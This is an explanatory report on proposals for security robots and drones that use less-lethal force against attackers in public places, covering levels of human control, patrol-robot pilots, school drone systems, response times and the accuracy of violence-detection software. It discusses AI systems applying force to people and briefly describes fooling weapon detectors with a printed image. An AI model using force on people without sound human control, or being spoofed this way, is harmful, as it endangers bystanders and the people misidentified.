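# AI-controlled robots that use less-lethal force against attackers in public places

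## What is proposed, and which security robots exist today

A security robot is a machine, usually with wheels and cameras, that patrols a place and watches for trouble. Cities, airports and shopping centres have tried such robots since the mid-2010s. A more ambitious proposal is for a robot or drone in a public place to recognise an attack and stop the attacker within seconds, using a sedative or some other means less likely to kill than a bullet. The rationale is that a machine could already be next to an attack when it starts, which police officers rarely are.

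Take a railway station in the evening rush. A man on the concourse pulls out a kitchen knife, stabs the person beside him and turns to the next. Some people run, some freeze, and one bystander goes for the man with a suitcase. A robot with a camera and a dart launcher stands at the ticket barriers, forty metres away. For the robot to help, all of this has to go right:

1. The software has to register an attack, as opposed to a scuffle, a prank or two friends play-fighting.
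2. The robot has to get within range while a crowd runs towards it and around it.
3. It has to pick out the attacker. By now the bystander may be the one holding the knife.
4. Somebody, or some program, has to judge that force is necessary (nothing milder would do) and proportionate (no greater than the threat warrants).
5. The weapon has to hit that man and nobody else, and work before he reaches another victim.
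6. He has to stay alive and under control until officers and medics arrive, and the robot's owner needs records good enough to show who or what made each choice, in case one of them was wrong.

The first five steps must all succeed. If each did so nine times in ten, independently of the others, all five would succeed only 59% of the time (0.9^5). Reaching 95% would require each step to succeed about 99 times in 100. Failures would probably cluster in practice, because a packed concourse makes both approaching and aiming harder, so the true figure would be somewhat above 59%. A police officer in the same station faces the same steps, so this is not an argument against robots in particular. But a convincing demonstration of one step, such as a good net gun, covers only a small part of what a buyer needs.

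The dart launcher is a *less-lethal weapon*, a device meant to stop a person with a lower risk of death than a firearm. The class includes pepper spray, tear gas, plastic bullets, net guns, and electric-shock weapons such as the Taser. All such devices have killed or can kill, although sellers often call them "non-lethal". The term "less-lethal" compares them only with guns. Using one on a person whom officers would otherwise have talked down adds risk.

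### Four levels of control

How much a human has to do before the weapon fires matters as much as the choice of weapon. Four arrangements cover the range.

| Level of control | What the machine does | What the human does | If the human does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control | Carries the camera and the weapon | Chooses the target and fires | No force |
| Human confirmation | Proposes a target and a use of force | Approves or refuses | No force |
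| Human veto | Selects a target and applies force after a short delay | Can cancel during the delay | Force |
| Autonomy | Selects a target and applies force | Has no part in that act | Force |

The last column deserves close reading because confirmation and veto can look alike on a sales slide, since both put a human "in charge". They differ when the radio link drops or the operator is looking at another screen. A robot that needs confirmation then holds its fire, so a man with a knife can continue his attack, while a robot that fires unless vetoed shoots its dart, whoever the target is.

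Makers mostly use the word "autonomous" to describe driving. A robot that steers itself around a station still counts as remote-controlled with respect to force if a remote operator carries out every use of it. Police1's *How to Buy Guide* (2024), which covers tactical robots for police buyers, describes "autonomous intervention units" that can apply non-lethal force "under remote human supervision". That could mean that a person must confirm each use of force, or only that a person can veto it. A city can find out which it is buying by asking whether the robot uses force when the supervisor doesn't respond.

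### The patrol robots in service

Proof News, a nonprofit newsroom, counted at least 21 deployments of security robots in the United States since 2015 and found that at least 13 had ended. Its reporters contacted contract holders and searched news articles, and 404 Media published the results in August 2026 as *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*. These figures do not give a failure rate, because both are minimums, a count based partly on news stories will over-represent robots that made news, and a pilot can end on schedule without anyone judging it a failure. Still, the reasons customers gave reflect poorly on the robots. Knightscope, a Silicon Valley company, had the most contracts and most of the cancellations.

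One of its robots worked in almost the same setting as the knife scene. New York's then mayor, Eric Adams, put it on the overnight shift at the Times Square subway station, and the city did not continue the programme after the pilot expired in 2024. City leaders did not answer when Proof News asked why. Without a reason, the decision is weak evidence about how well the robot performed, though the city would presumably have kept the robot if it had been very pleased with it.

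A pilot in Dublin, a city outside Columbus, Ohio, is better documented. Vugrincic (2026), in *DubBot robot 'retires' from Dublin police after less than a year*, reported that a Knightscope robot patrolled a parking garage there from July 25, 2025, until the city ended the pilot on May 12, 2026. The robot identified no criminal incidents and contributed to no arrests. Proof News places it in a downtown park, but according to Vugrincic, the park was to get a second robot, which never went into service. Dublin paid $128,080 for the pair and expected $60,532 back, which leaves $67,548, or roughly $230 for each day of patrol. The city's spokeswoman said that the technology did not fully meet operational needs. Fox News reported in *Cyber expert says 'Robo-Cops' are a reality that 'could' happen* that the city also fitted the garage with gate arms and mirrors.

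Without a count of offences in the garage over the same period, a score of zero could mean either that the robot missed crimes or that there were none. Serious attacks are far rarer than parking-garage theft, so a robot designed to respond to them could run for years without producing any evidence of whether it works.

The most useful case is a one-month test of a Knightscope robot at San Antonio International Airport in 2024, because the robot had to react to something. A spokesperson told Proof News that it struggled with badge scanning, communication and navigation. It also did not respond efficiently when a door alarm sounded. The airport declined a one-year lease at $21,000. Responding to an alarm at a known door is much easier than responding to a stabbing in a moving crowd with no alarm to signal it.

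In 2016 an unarmed Knightscope robot at a Silicon Valley shopping centre rolled over the foot of a 16-month-old boy. The company said the robot had veered to avoid the child, who then ran backwards into it. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, told Proof News that AI decision systems do well in narrow circumstances but can perform "miserably" in situations outside their training data. She was speaking generally, but a crowd panicking in a concourse is a good example of such a situation.

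Knightscope has moved towards combining its robots with human guards. It bought a guard company in 2026, and Bosch (2026), in *Knightscope Details K7 Rollout Plans, Security Integration Challenges*, describes this combined strategy.

Newer machines elsewhere have more sophisticated surveillance. Dubai's police showed a driverless patrol vehicle, the DPR2, at the World Police Summit 2026. It can identify people carrying bladed weapons, street fights and thefts, according to Gulf News' *Dubai Police robot patrol can identify wanted people and vehicles* (2026). If it works as described, it could perform the first step of the station scene, but the account comes from a police officer at an exhibition stand and gives no error rates. When the vehicle detects a knife, it alerts the operations room, and officers handle the response. Patrol vehicles in a Beijing development zone likewise send alerts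 about "abnormal behaviors" to a command centre (Beijing Daily, 2025). Police in Raleigh, North Carolina, are considering driverless cars that would follow preset downtown routes and stream video, according to Wardwell and Wilkinson's *Could Driverless Patrol Cars Be Next?* (2026). Amazon's new indoor patrol robot has a siren and a two-way speaker but cannot intervene physically, according to StartupCafe's *Amazon lansează roboți de pază cu inteligență artificială, pentru firme și locuințe* (2026).

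Robot dogs are used mostly for inspection and bomb work. Seattle's bomb squad, for example, bought a Boston Dynamics Spot (TechSpot, *Seattle police bomb squad buys $360,000 Spot robot dog*, 2026). Remotely piloted drones for schools are a separate product line, intended for more forceful use.

Nearly all security robots on patrol today film and report. Over a decade of using them, buyers have learned something about navigation, reliability and cost, but next to nothing about steps four and five, because these robots carried no weapons and made no decisions about force. A council may hear that "robots have patrolled safely for years", but that record is little evidence of whether robots can use force safely.

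### Deterrence and surveillance

Makers claim that people behave better when a robot is watching, even an unarmed one. The evidence for this is thin, and the views cited here are informed opinions. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, told Proof News that the robots' visible cameras can in some cases deter crime without the cost of a salary. He also called the robots "security theater" and said it is not clear that they prevent or solve crimes better than people do. Steve Rosta, a retired highway patrol officer who co-owns a security firm, thinks the cameras may deter crime but prefers human guards, which his firm sells.

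The closest thing to data comes from Salem, Oregon, where three robots from the company Daxbot spent three months deterring trespassers in a downtown parking garage. Police Sergeant Trevor Morrison said that complaints were "drastically down" after the pilot ended in April 2026, but he could not say whether the cause was traffic-calming devices or "residual results" of the patrols. Without a comparison garage, either could explain the drop. The city did not fund further patrols. At a mixed-use campus in Tempe, Arizona, Daxbots used to order a visitor named Adam Pioth to leave. He filmed himself outwitting one, and the clip appeared on *America's Funniest Home Videos*.

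Even a solid finding that robots deter crime in a parking garage would not carry over to the station. Trespassers and car thieves want to avoid witnesses, but a man who stabs strangers on a crowded concourse is already acting in front of hundreds of people, so one more camera is unlikely to deter him.

The surveillance objection is better supported. Critics say that even if patrol robots do little about crime, they record everyone who passes. Brian Hofer, who runs the privacy group Secure Justice, described the result to Proof News as a mass surveillance system that nobody can hide from. This is plausible because some of the robots can carry facial recognition and licence-plate readers, and the Salem machines recorded plate numbers and shared data with the police.

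Outside agencies have searched such data from fixed cameras without authorisation. The Police Accountability Board of Berkeley, California (Berkeley PAB, 2026) described another city where someone had switched on a statewide search feature, without notice, on 29 of 30 plate-reading cameras. Over more than a year, more than 250 other California agencies ran about 600,000 unauthorised searches, until the police chief shut all the cameras down. In Berkeley, a police audit found that outside agencies had searched the city's plate data using the terms "ICE" and "CBP", the initials of the federal immigration and border agencies. A robot's camera feeds the same kind of database, and because it moves, it can cover places where no council approved a camera.

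Public anger alone has ended some deployments of security robots. The New York Police Department returned a leased Boston Dynamics robot dog in 2021 after an outcry in which Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez accused the city of testing "surveillance ground drones" on poor communities of colour. In 2017, a San Francisco animal shelter gave up its Knightscope robot after a story spread that the machine was there to deter homeless encampments (Morris, 2017, *San Francisco Security Robot Fired After Public Outcry*). The shelter said it had received hundreds of messages inciting violence and vandalism against its building. An armed robot would face the same objections. Its defenders might answer that stopping stabbings justifies its cameras in a way that patrolling a parking garage does not, but that seems right to me only if the robot does stop stabbings.

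### China's RT-G

The RT-G is the patrol robot that most resembles the proposal. It is a sealed ball about 0.8 metres across that rolls on land and water, driven by a swinging internal pendulum. Wang You of Zhejiang University led the team that developed it. Global Times' *Chinese researchers develop amphibious spherical robot assisting in police patrol* (2024) reports his claims that it has a top speed of 35 kilometres per hour and that its attachments include net guns, tear spray, smoke bombs and acoustic devices. Futurism quotes him as saying that the robot can identify, track and capture an enemy "after modular modification", which suggests that the basic machine does none of these. In September 2026 Chinese state television still showed the ball with a net launcher and tear gas, according to RT en Español's *¿Jubilará a los policías humanos?* (2026).

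People have seen the robot do much less in service. Zhu, Zhou and Wei (2024), in *Spherical robot joins police patrols in east China city*, described the ball rolling beside a squad of special police through the streets of Wenzhou. They attributed the scenes of pursuit, combat and net guns to a promotional clip. Those scenes still drew coverage two years later. eWeek's *China Tests Autonomous ‘Spherical’ Robot Police Unit in Cities* (2026) described footage of the robot chasing suspects and knocking them down, but noted that the videos date from 2024 and do not prove that autonomous enforcement is ready.

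Accounts also conflict on whether the robot drives itself. Global Times described a video as showing the robot moving without human control. New Atlas' *Chinese police trial amphibious crime-fighting robot sphere* judged from the videos that an operator was steering it. The article also found the robot wobbly in turns and pointed out that a suspect could escape up a flight of stairs, which is a serious limitation in a railway station. Neither account makes clear who would fire the net.

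The ball would be a weapon even with nothing attached, and knocking a suspect down with it is a serious use of force. It reportedly weighs 125 to 160 kilograms, so at full speed it would have roughly 6 to 7.5 kilojoules of kinetic energy, four or five times that of an 80-kilogram adult running at six metres per second.

Few of these robots seem to exist. *Hangzhou-developed spherical patrol robot ventures into overseas markets* (Du, 2025) reported that in early 2025 some companies had bought one or two samples for testing, and that the maker expected output worth 10 million yuan that year. At the stated manufacturing cost of 300,000 to 400,000 yuan each, that is at most about 33 robots. 404 Media reports that the Federal Communications Commission recently banned imports of foreign-made mobile robots, so an American city might not be able to import one.

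### Machines that have acted on people

Police have used robots against people before. *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’* (Har and Lauer, 2022) recounts how Dallas officers killed a sniper in 2016 with explosives on a robot. *California Deputies Used Drone With Magnet to Disarm Suspect During Standoff* (2026) reports that Sacramento County deputies used a drone with a magnet to take a weapon from an armed suspect. This is encouraging for anyone who wants robots to end violence without shooting, but the deputies had planned the operation and already knew who the suspect was. The station robot would have no time to plan and could not be certain who the attacker was.

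Companies have begun to advertise robots that could protect people from attackers. Global Times' *Humanoid robot traffic police on duty at 2026 Hangzhou Marathon* (2026) reports a claim by Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, that its H2-X humanoid could shield a person from an attack. The humanoids on duty at that marathon, however, monitored traffic and broadcast warnings.

In October 2026, a 16-year-old girl in Cologne complained that a small humanoid robot had come up behind her outside a fast-food restaurant and harassed her, according to Daily Pakistan's *Robot ‘Harassing’ Teen Girl in Germany prompts Police Investigation* (2026). It was a private machine with no security role. Police detained two alleged operators, aged 16 and 19, and seized the robot and their phones. Investigators are trying to establish whether the pair steered it live or had programmed its movements beforehand.

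## Whether a robot could reach an attack in time

The best argument for putting a robot in a station or a school is that many attacks end before the police arrive. If most of the harm happens in the first two or three minutes, even officers a few streets away will usually arrive too late. How much it would help to have a robot already on site depends on how long attacks last and which part of the delay the robot would remove.

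### How long attacks last and who ends them

The most useful figures are American and cover only gun attacks. The FBI's *Active Shooter Incidents in the United States, 2024* (2025) describes 24 attacks in which someone tried to kill people in a populated area. It gives times for the four at schools, which lasted an average of 3 minutes 18 seconds from the first shot until the shooter was dead or in custody. In those four attacks, the first officer arrived an average of 1 minute 48 seconds after dispatch.

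Three of the four shooters killed themselves before any officer arrived, even though the average police response time was 90 seconds shorter than the average attack. The attacks were timed from the first shot, but the police response was timed from when a dispatcher sent a car. Before that, somebody had to understand what was happening, call for help and get through. The averages suggest that this took about a minute and a half, possibly more, though four cases are too few for a firm estimate. This delay matters a great deal for robots, because a robot that waits for a person to press a button loses the same time.

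The 24 attacks involved 25 shooters. Police stopped only nine of them at the scene, arresting five (one of them the next day) and killing four. Another four killed themselves before police arrived. The remaining 12 left, and police caught most of them elsewhere. Leaving doesn't always end the attack, since six of the 24 spread over several locations.

The FBI counted 34 attacks in 2025, according to WaterISAC's *FBI Report* (2026), a notice from a security information service for water utilities. In *Missing school shootings in the FBI's 2025 Active Shooter report*, David Riedman, who created the K-12 School Shooting Database, counts five in which police killed the shooter or the shooter died by suicide when police arrived, and concludes that 85% ended without police intervention. That figure is probably too high, because his five leave out every arrest, and some of the arrested attackers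 may have given up because police had arrived. The Rockefeller Institute of Government's *Mass Public Shootings* (2026) uses a narrower definition and lists 20 attacks for the same year, in which seven attackers were killed, six were in custody afterwards, four died by suicide and three fled. The share of attacks that police end therefore depends heavily on what one counts, but on any of these counts many attackers finish or leave before anyone stops them.

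In 2024, two off-duty officers working as guards at Lakewood Church in Houston killed a woman armed with a rifle after she had wounded two people. The case shows the value of having defenders already on site, but it supports human guards at least as much as robots. At Perry High School in Iowa that same year, a gunman wounded a civilian who intervened, and the civilian died ten days later. A robot could take that risk in a person's place.

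These numbers may not carry over well to a city. Half of the 2024 attacks happened in open spaces such as roads and neighbourhoods, and a robot only helps where somebody has stationed one. The FBI's definition also requires a firearm, so its figures would exclude the man with the kitchen knife on the station concourse. A man with a knife has to get to each victim, which probably means fewer victims per minute than with a gun, and people can outrun him or fight back. His attack might last longer than a shooting or end sooner, so the gun figures are at best a rough guide to it.

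### The Campus Guardian Angel drones

Mithril Defense, a company in Austin, Texas, sells schools a system called Campus Guardian Angel, which is fairly similar to the station robot. Its drones wait in armoured boxes near the ceiling. Each is about the size of a pizza and weighs about a kilogram. The drones are remote-controlled, and the company says that artificial intelligence does not operate them, according to Geo News' *Drones to fight school shooters?* (2026).

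A response starts when a staff member presses a panic button or uses an app. Pilots in Austin then launch the nearest drones over an internet link and steer them with a 3D map of the school. According to Straight Arrow's *Company wants to deploy drones to stop school shootings*, their team also includes one person who tracks the gunman, another who picks the best views from the school's cameras, and a tactical commander, who typically has hostage-rescue experience. Four liaisons talk to teachers and to police at the scene.

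In *Three Florida school districts to test drones to protect against active shooters* (Prieur, 2025), Justin Marston, the chief executive, explains how the operators escalate force. The drone first sounds a siren while the operators order the person to drop the gun and lie down. If that fails, they use pepper spray. If the person still doesn't stop, they fly the drone into them at 50 or 60 miles an hour, which Marston compares to a blow from a baseball bat. A company official told Geo News that when the attacker is already shooting people, the operators skip the warning and go straight to pepper gel or ramming.

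Police1's *Could drones stop a school shooter?* gives the company's targets as launching within five seconds of the alert, reaching the attacker within 15 and incapacitating him within 60. Marston says his team will ask local police for permission to use force but won't wait for it in an emergency. NewsNation's *Texas startup using drones to stop active school shooters* gives the 15-second target as *locating* the shooter, in which case the drone may still have to fly to him. The flying seems feasible, since a drone covers about 22 metres a second at 50 miles an hour, and Deltona High School in Florida, the first customer, planned for 39 drones in one building.

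#### Where the drones are in use

Deltona began using the system in the fall of 2026. By the summer, two more schools in Florida, five in Georgia and one in Colorado had signed up or had places in state programmes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters*. Florida put $557,000 into its pilot and Georgia put in a similar sum. The Colorado school, a charter academy, planned to pay for its own drones.

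Progress has been slower than the company hoped. High Plains Public Radio's *Texas company pitches drone response to school shootings* (March 2026) reported that three Florida schools would probably go live by the end of that month. In October, Police1 named only one live school, Deltona, and officials said the system was not yet operational in at least five of the participating schools. A spokesperson for Broward County, one of the three Florida districts, said the district had not authorised any specific drone capabilities, including pepper spray.

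Nobody has used the drones in a real shooting, but there had been 25 demonstrations by March 2026. At a high school in Boerne, Texas, first responders ran drills in which drones scouted for threats and carried medical supplies to actors. At another demonstration, two drones circled a dummy gunman until an officer came in. Marston also told Boise State Public Radio's *3 states are testing out drones as a way to stop school shootings* (2026) about joint exercises with a Texas school district and the FBI. A buyer would learn more from a trial in which outsiders timed the drones against someone who knew where the boxes were and was trying to beat them. No such trial seems to have been published.

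The Florida pilot will not settle whether a robot could reach an attack in time either. The state plans to count violent incidents, measure response times to threats, and survey people on whether they feel safer. But The Washington Post has recorded 435 school shootings since 1999, or about 16 a year, and the United States has roughly 100,000 public schools. At average risk, the nine pilot schools would see one shooting in about 700 years. False alarms will come much sooner, so the pilot could show how the team handles them.

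### Doors, moving gunmen and other objections

The drones can't fly through a closed door. They can break some windows with a lance, but not windows with ballistic film, according to Blad (2026), in *Drones to Stop School Shootings*. Closed doors matter because the same staff buttons that can summon the drones can also trigger a lockdown, in which doors are shut. The drones could then easily reach a gunman in a corridor, but a closed door would stand between them and a gunman who had got into a classroom with his victims.

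Marston has said that the 2022 massacre in Uvalde, Texas, inspired the project. A gunman killed 19 children and two teachers there, and police took 77 minutes to reach and kill him. But officers were in the building for most of that time, outside the classroom. Laura Carno, a firearms trainer, made this point to The Washington Times (2025), and added that a killer can keep shooting despite distractions. The company's best reply is that a drone could have entered the room ahead of the officers, once somebody opened the door or broke a window. That might have made the officers less reluctant to enter, but this benefit has little to do with the drone arriving within 15 seconds.

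Michael Dorn, a school safety consultant who testifies as an expert witness in trials over school shootings, told Blad that gunmen in past attacks moved very fast and that several teachers often press their buttons at once. By the time the team in Austin works out which alarm is nearest to the gunman, he may be in another wing. The company says its staff can follow him on the school's cameras and talk to the teachers who raised the alarm. This might work well in a building with good cameras, and a timed trial could check whether it does.

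Marston accepts that a gunman could shoot a drone down. He has cited Ukrainian special forces who told him they lost only one drone to gunfire in 600 missions, but enemy soldiers in the open, facing drones that can kill them, are a poor guide to whether a teenager in a school corridor could hit a drone that uses pepper spray. Having several drones is better protection in a school, because the pilots can send another if the gunman hits one.

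Kenneth Trump, a school security consultant, doubts that the system will work outside demonstrations and would rather schools spent the money on staff who know the children. Marston puts the cost at about $20,000 a year for an 80,000-square-foot school, less than a security officer's salary, according to CBS News' *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters*. That seems to be the price for a school that has already bought the drones, at about $3,000 each, since leasing them costs about twice as much per square foot. The comparison with an officer is also somewhat unfair, because an officer can break up fights and notice troubled students as well as respond to shootings.

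### The Penn State experiment

The best evidence that a robot could reduce the harm from an attack comes from virtual reality. In *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (McClurg, 2025), 150 men at Pennsylvania State University played a school shooter in a virtual copy of Columbine High School. Another 22 people started but didn't finish or had equipment trouble. Each man wore a headset, moved by making walking motions and had five minutes to shoot as many virtual students and teachers as he could. Each floor had one wheeled robot that drove itself. The robots carried nothing that could injure the shooter and could only distract him or get in his way.

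The experiment varied how the robot moved and how it distracted the shooter. A "passive" robot followed him at five metres, while an "aggressive" one raced to where a model predicted he would be five seconds later. The distraction was the robot's presence alone, flashing lights and a siren, or lights, a siren and puffs of smoke. McClurg dropped two of the six combinations because people in early trials rarely noticed a passive robot without smoke. That left four robot groups and a group with no robot, with about 30 men in each.

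| Condition | Average number of victims |
|---|---|
| No robot | 35.2 |
| Aggressive robot, presence only | 32.1 |
| Aggressive robot, lights and siren | 29.2 |
| Passive robot, lights, siren and smoke | 24.8 |
| Aggressive robot, lights, siren and smoke | 18.8 |

The last row shows the main result, 46.6% fewer victims than with no robot. The difference is statistically significant, with a *p*-value of 0.001 after correction for the number of comparisons in the study. The *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the robot had no effect.

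The average over all four robot groups, 26.2 victims, is less convincing. Its *p*-value is 0.008 before the correction and 0.057 after it, just over the usual threshold of 0.05. The average is also an odd measure, because it depends on how many of the groups had smoke. With one smoke group instead of two, it would have been worse.

Smoke accounted for most of the reduction in victims. Adding it to an aggressive robot that already had lights and a siren cut the average number of victims from 29.2 to 18.8, a difference that remains significant after the correction. Lights and a siren alone had little effect. Going by the published means and standard deviations, the difference between 35.2 and 29.2 would not be significant even without a correction (*t* is about 1.6, and it would need to be roughly 2). This is a reason for caution about any product that starts with a siren and a strobe light,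 although the experiment didn't test pepper gel or ramming, which might work much better.

Smoke also makes it harder for everyone else to see. The study counted the shooter's victims but did not measure other harm, such as bystanders failing to find the exit or officers being unable to see whom they are aiming at. McClurg lists slower evacuation as a topic for later work. The 46.6% benefit therefore does not account for one of the main drawbacks of smoke.

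The simulation also made the virtual robots' task easier. Cameras gave them the shooter's position at every moment, and their sensors and motors never failed or lagged. Their top speed was 30% above the participant's walking speed. The real robot they imitate has a top speed of 1.7 metres per second, so a running person would outrun it. The five minutes of shooting also gave the virtual robots more time to act than the average school attack of 2024 would have.

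The paper describes the no-robot group as part of this study in one place and as coming from an earlier study in another. If it came from an earlier study, participants were not randomly assigned to face a robot or not, and the 46.6% figure is less reliable. The finding about smoke would hold either way, because it comes from comparing groups within the same experiment.

Earlier work by the same laboratory found that role-players matched real school shooters on shots fired, accuracy and number of victims. This supports using students to simulate how attackers shoot, but it is weaker evidence of how an attacker who expects to die would react to a siren.

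### A time budget

The two rough estimates below show which delays matter most. The fast case assumes that Campus Guardian Angel meets its targets and that someone raises the alarm within five seconds. The slow case assumes a late alarm, some hesitation, and a ground robot with a sedative dart.

| Stage | Fast case (seconds) | Slow case (seconds) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection: someone or something raises the alarm | 5 | 90 | Fast: assumed. Slow: the lag that the 2024 school attacks suggest |
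| Decision: someone confirms the threat and sends the robot | 5 | 20 | Fast: company target for launch. Slow: assumed |
| Travel to the attacker | 10 | 24 | Fast: company target. Slow: 40 metres at 1.7 metres per second |
| Effect: the attacker can no longer hurt anyone | 45 | 180 | Fast: company target. Slow: an assumed three minutes for a sedative to work |
| **Total** | **65** | **314** | |

The average school attack of 2024 lasted 198 seconds. In the fast case, the robot ends such an attack about a third of the way through. If the harm were spread evenly over the attack, that would prevent two thirds of it. The true figure is probably lower, since Marston says that most of the shooting happens in the first 120 seconds. However, pepper gel that hits the gunman's face 20 seconds into the attack might spoil his aim well before he is incapacitated. In the slow case, the drug takes effect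 almost two minutes after the attack has ended.

Changing one stage at a time is more informative than comparing the totals. Replacing the fast drone with the slow ground robot raises the total from 65 seconds to 79. Keeping the fast drone but using the sedative raises it to 200 seconds, by which time the attack is over even if every other stage goes perfectly. Waiting for a human to approve the shot would add some seconds to the decision stage, but they would make little difference unless the weapon worked quickly.

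Speed of travel is therefore one of the less important numbers, although most of the advertising features it. Doubling the drone's speed would save five seconds. A late alarm adds 85 seconds, which the company doesn't count because it starts timing when somebody presses the button. On a station concourse, there may be nobody whose job it is to press one. Software that recognised the first blow could save most of those 85 seconds, provided that it didn't also send the robot after people who were only play-fighting.

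## Recognising an attack and the attacker

Software that replaced people in raising the alarm on a station concourse would have to ignore hundreds of millions of harmless visits and, in a struggle, identify the attacker. Researchers have often measured how well software detects violence in short video clips, and many of the scores look good. They have published far less about false alarms in real crowds, and very little about telling an attacker from a defender.

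### Four kinds of detector

An *object detector* searches individual camera images for things shaped like weapons. It draws a box around each one and gives it a label, such as "knife", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. School gun-detection products work this way. Biometric Update's *UK police force to test robot dog equipped with AI analytics* quotes the designer of a robot dog for Nottinghamshire Police, who says its camera can detect handguns, knives, baseball bats and hammers. The article gives no error rates.

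Object detectors can't detect an unarmed attack, such as a man pushing people onto train tracks. They also can't tell whether someone is attacking with an object or only carrying it, and most people who carry a hammer through a station have it for work. Detectors can also struggle with unusual weapons. *Real-Time Threat Detection from Surveillance Cameras using Machine Learning* (2026) notes that public training images mainly show guns and knives and come from outside India, so it adds 336 smartphone frames of iron, wooden and plastic rods.

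A *violence classifier* takes a few seconds of video and outputs one score for the whole clip. The classifiers in *Privacy-Preserving Smart Surveillance with Cross-Dataset Violence Detection and Decentralized Evidence Governance* (Coşkun, Çolhak and colleagues, 2026) take 16 evenly spaced frames from a clip and shrink each to 224 by 224 pixels. At that size, a person at the far end of a concourse may be only a few pixels wide. A related system, the *anomaly detector*, gives a high score to any unusual activity, violent or not.

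Sound detectors score microphone audio for screams, gunshots and similar noises. Their advantage is that sound travels around corners and through crowds that block a camera. But the research mostly combines sound with video, and realistic recordings are scarce. *PiercingEye* (2025) describes XD-Violence as the only large collection for violence detection that has both sound and video. Much of it is edited web and film footage, which is why Borodin, Kondrashov and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Compact VLMs for Clip-Level Surveillance Anomaly Detection Under Weak Supervision*, left it out of their tests. Film soundtracks are also a poor guide to how a station sounds, with its announcements and squealing brakes. *Aligning First, Then Fusing* (2025) found that detectors combining sound and video improved as their training data grew, so the shortage of realistic recordings probably matters.

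The newest type is the *vision-language model*, which takes in video frames and a written question, and answers in words. An operator could tell it to ignore people who are hugging, without retraining it. But small models of this type can be very sensitive to the wording of the prompt. In tests by Borodin and colleagues, one small model caught 75% of the abnormal clips when the prompt gave a short definition, but only 10% when it included worked examples. Further training on labelled surveillance clips brought both figures to about 85%.

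With all four types, the operator usually chooses a threshold, and the system raises an alarm when the score exceeds it. A lower threshold catches more attacks but produces more false alarms. A sensible way to set it is to run the software on ordinary footage from the station's own cameras, find the threshold that gives a tolerable number of false alarms a day, and then measure how many staged attacks the system misses at that setting. Developers can also require a weapon to appear in several consecutive frames, as in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026). This removes momentary errors but delays the alarm slightly, and it doesn't prevent longer errors, such as when an umbrella looks like a rifle for ten seconds.

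### Scores on test videos

The weapon detector in that framework found 90.2% of the weapons (its *recall*) in 2,191 images that its developers had kept out of training, and 94.3% of its alarms were correct (its *precision*). These are good scores, but precision depends heavily on the proportion of images that contain a weapon, which was about four in five in this test.

The best small vision-language model in the study by Borodin and colleagues had a precision of 98.4% and a recall of 85.7% on UCF-Crime, a collection of surveillance videos that show either crimes and accidents or normal activity. The published scores imply 2 false alarms among 112 normal clips, a rate of 1.8%. Precision was this high because more than half of the clips were abnormal. If only one clip in 1,000 were abnormal, and the model's recall and false-alarm rate stayed the same, fewer than 5% of its alarms would be correct.

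The model's task was also easier than a robot's would be. For videos longer than a minute, the researchers gave the model 32 frames spread over the entire recording, including the aftermath, whereas a robot would have to act on the first few seconds. The model took 2.8 seconds to process a clip, not counting the time needed to record it.

Classifiers also perform worse on footage from sources they were not trained on. Coşkun and colleagues trained three versions of their classifier on each of three collections of clips, then tested them on unseen clips from the same collection and from the other two.

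| Collection used for training | Accuracy on the same collection | Accuracy on the other collections |
|---|---|---|
| SCVD (CCTV-style street footage) | 99% | 63–70% |
| RWF-2000 (real fights and non-fights) | 79–83% | 66–72% |
| Real-Life Violence Situations (mixed sources) | 96–97% | 58–63% |

Guessing would score about 50% on a collection with equal numbers of violent and normal clips. A classifier that is almost perfect on its own collection can therefore do little better than guessing on another, presumably because it has partly learned the camera angles and lighting of its training clips. A product may really score 99% in the seller's test and still fail in the buyer's station.

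Classifiers do better when their training footage is more varied. Those trained on two collections scored 67–79% on the third. The best classifier trained on all three scored 93.5% overall, but only 82.8% on the RWF-2000 clips. A classifier trained partly on a station's own footage would probably score higher there than the figures in the right-hand column of the table. The station could supply years of footage of normal activity, which should reduce false alarms, but hardly any of real attacks.

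Anomaly detectors do even worse on unfamiliar footage. The best method in *Structured Evidence Selection for Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) had an AUC of about 56% when it was trained on one collection of videos and tested on another. AUC is the probability that the software scores a random abnormal example higher than a random normal one, so 50% is chance. Part of the drop may come from the collections defining "abnormal" differently, since one covers crimes and the other covers unusual behaviour on a campus. But what counts as abnormal in a station would differ too, so a detector used there could have the same problem.

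Vision-language models might cope better with new places because they learn from much broader material. *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video* (Benschop, Meo and colleagues, 2025) tested four small models on RWF-2000 without extra training. Their accuracy was 82–86%, close to that of the classifiers trained on RWF-2000, and their false-positive rates ranged from 8.5% to 24.5%. Benschop and colleagues concluded that the models show promise for simple tasks such as detecting fights but are "not yet reliable enough for complex, autonomous surveillance". Similar models in *Frugal Federated Learning for Violence Detection* (2025) also did worse on RWF-2000 than on Real-Life Violence Situations, so their accuracy still depends on the footage despite their broad training.

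Benschop and colleagues also tried blurring faces. Accuracy fell for all four models, and false positives rose by 2 to 10.5 percentage points. A council that asks for blurred faces to address privacy objections to surveillance may therefore get more false alarms.

None of these papers tested the largest models of 2026, which would probably do better but would need more computing time or a link to a data centre. Even a perfect score on a few hundred clips would not be enough for a robot that uses force. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below one in a million, a tester needs about three million harmless cases with no false alarms.

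### Toy guns, play-fights and defenders

Even a robot with perfect eyesight would make some errors, because some harmless people look like attackers. Colledanchise (2021), in *Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots*, gives the invented example of a police drone that enters an abandoned building where people are playing airsoft, a game with replica guns. The drone detects a woman shooting at a man with a rifle and stuns her with a Taser. Human officers make the same kind of mistake. Colledanchise cites Swedish police who killed a disabled man carrying a toy gun, and an officer who opened fire because he thought an autistic man was holding his therapist hostage.

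People could also cause such errors on purpose. Colledanchise showed a printed picture of a fire extinguisher to a commercial image-recognition service, which labelled it a fire extinguisher with 94% confidence. If a weapon detector has the same weakness, a prankster could make a stranger appear armed by taping a picture of a gun to their rucksack. Borodin and colleagues explicitly excluded deliberate deception from their tests.

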